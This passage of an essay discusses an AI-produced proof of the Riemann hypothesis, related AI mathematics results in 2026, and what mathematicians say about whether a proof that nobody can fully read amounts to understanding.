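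Alpöge admitted that he didn't understand the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He also had the proof written out in ordinary mathematical language. Its first theorem began by noting that a number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½. He said this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was not fit to publish, but three days later he said the page count had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still too long for anyone to read with care.

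### What mathematicians want from a proof

Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford, a leading expert on primes, said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Until recently, a proof that convinced mathematicians also had to explain something to them, because they could check it only by following the reasoning. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand, but Calegari defended Alpöge and said that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

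Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who often writes about AI, uses the word "penumbra" for the extra insight people gain while looking for a proof. Someone who has spent months on failed attempts knows which steps matter and why the obvious shortcuts don't work. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes Tao's five stages of the work: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. AI and Lean speed up the first two, but Tao doesn't think they can manage the other three alone.

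A rival manuscript shows that a human-written proof in ordinary prose can be worth less than one nobody can read. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians at Stanford released a draft of about 940 pages in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalised form of the hypothesis. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, thought the proof credible and saw no major gaps, but Masullo said the draft was not ready to submit or circulate.

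A public project of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, they had found 293 statements that were false as printed, and that the whole claim rests on a single step equivalent to the hypothesis. Many of the false statements may be slips that Masullo can correct. That step is much more serious, because an argument that assumes something equivalent to its conclusion proves nothing, so for now the draft is not a proof.

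### AI results that people soon digested

Most of the year's AI mathematics has been easier to understand. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased model. One of them proved the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it keeps the zeros away from the edge of the region where they could lie but doesn't confine them to a line. Maksym Radziwiłł, of New York University, called the papers on it horribly written. Within weeks, according to Superinteressante, he said that he had reduced the 49-page argument to half a page. A half-page version for an expert leaves out a lot, but it means that the idea can be stated briefly. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says that the argument uses mostly familiar ideas, which people "maybe either hadn't had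 the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine.

Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of simple conditions. According to the hypothesis, each extra variable multiplies the worst-case solving time by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. For any such factor, the new algorithms are faster than that once there are enough variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

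In November the company Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about typical random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed it, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

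A paper that readers find impenetrable can still lead to a human proof. In August the French mathematician Youness Lamzouri gave up on a paper by Claude about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis after two hours, because it was too complicated and "not human". The same month, Claude showed that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from a previous record of slightly more than five twelfths. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) lists a new proof of that result by Lamzouri, dated September. In November, Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, derived the same bound from two older papers by human mathematicians, and asked whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. In this case the AI found a result that was already within human reach but that nobody had thought to look for.

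### Length or depth

The 17 million lines are less alarming than they sound. Anthropic reports that Claude used 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, and many number theorists understand his proof. Alpöge said his own 17 million lines were "full of garbage". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of Alpöge's code with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Both prove the same theorems as the original.

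The part of the proof left after the cutting is harder to understand. Tao says it seems to use the full power of modern work on the *Langlands programme*, a network of conjectures that connects distant parts of mathematics, and another mathematician said it seems to contain nearly all the number theory of the past fifty years. People created all of that work, so no single ingredient is beyond human understanding, but few if any individuals know all of it. Similarly, the earlier classification of the *finite simple groups*, the building blocks of symmetry, fills around 10,000 pages by about a hundred people, and hardly anyone has read it all.

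Some theorems may have no short proof. If a formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement, a computer could decide whether a given statement was provable by checking every text up to that length. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no program can decide this for all statements. So whatever formula we choose, some theorem's shortest proof will be longer than the limit it gives.

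Many of these theorems would be as hopeless for an AI as for us. In between, there could be proofs of a million pages that an AI could understand as a whole and we could only check by machine. That would be a real gap in understanding, but it would matter less if the proof were only a long calculation, as it might be for a statement about the trillionth digit of pi, because there would be no deeper reason for us to miss.

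Readers have already found the structure of the Riemann proof, so it looks like more than a calculation. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the proof, divides it into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the hypothesis. The table lists the attempts to write the proof out for people.

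| Account | Length | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Proofs of thirteen hypotheses on which the hard estimate rests |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Steps that it lists as taken on trust |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's write-up | 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's write-up | 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |
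| Olga Holtz's note | 6 pages | A proof of the hard estimate |

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* gives the lengths of the two longest and notes that AI did much of the work on both.

The shortest and most recent is Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2 December 2026). It takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. If a zero lay off Riemann's line, the sum would sometimes grow so large that its average exceeded a certain limit. So if the average stays under the limit, the hypothesis is true. A mathematician can follow this half of the argument in an afternoon. The other half, that the average does stay under the limit, uses the chain of theta lifts, and Holtz doesn't derive it.

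Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, says the first accounts of the proof covered only the surface 15 to 20 per cent. His group spent four days on the rest, using several dozen AI agents and hundreds of prompts from mathematicians to keep the agents from getting lost. He told srednja.hr, in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, that a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years.

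In November the obstacle was length, which shrank within a week. Now it is depth, meaning how much a reader has to know and how many layers of construction they have to keep straight. This looks like a practical gap of the kind Deutsch expects people to close with better tools, and the tools are already doing much to close it. MeteoWeb reports that even Holtz had help from ChatGPT. But reading with an AI's help brings back the question about the poodles. If the agents keep track of the layers while the mathematicians approve each one, there may be nobody who understands the whole, even if someone understands each step.

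Someone who understands a proof can say which step would fail if the statement were slightly changed, and can use the idea elsewhere. On 29 November, Axiom extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, though Axiom is itself an AI company and its version still assumes three published theorems. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, told Wired that he expects mathematicians to shorten the proof to under 10,000 readable pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*. Slijepčević hopes for more than a shorter proof. Several elegant partial proofs of the hypothesis each lack one or two pieces, and he wants to see whether an idea in the theta lifts can supply one of them.

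How much people end up understanding will also depend on how well AI can teach. Tao calls its record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. If AI became far better than us at proving theorems but stayed poor at explaining them, we would have more and more results that we could use but not understand. An AI that was better than us at everything would also be a better teacher than any person. We would then fail to understand only what the best possible teacher could not teach us in a human lifetime, and nobody has yet found an example.
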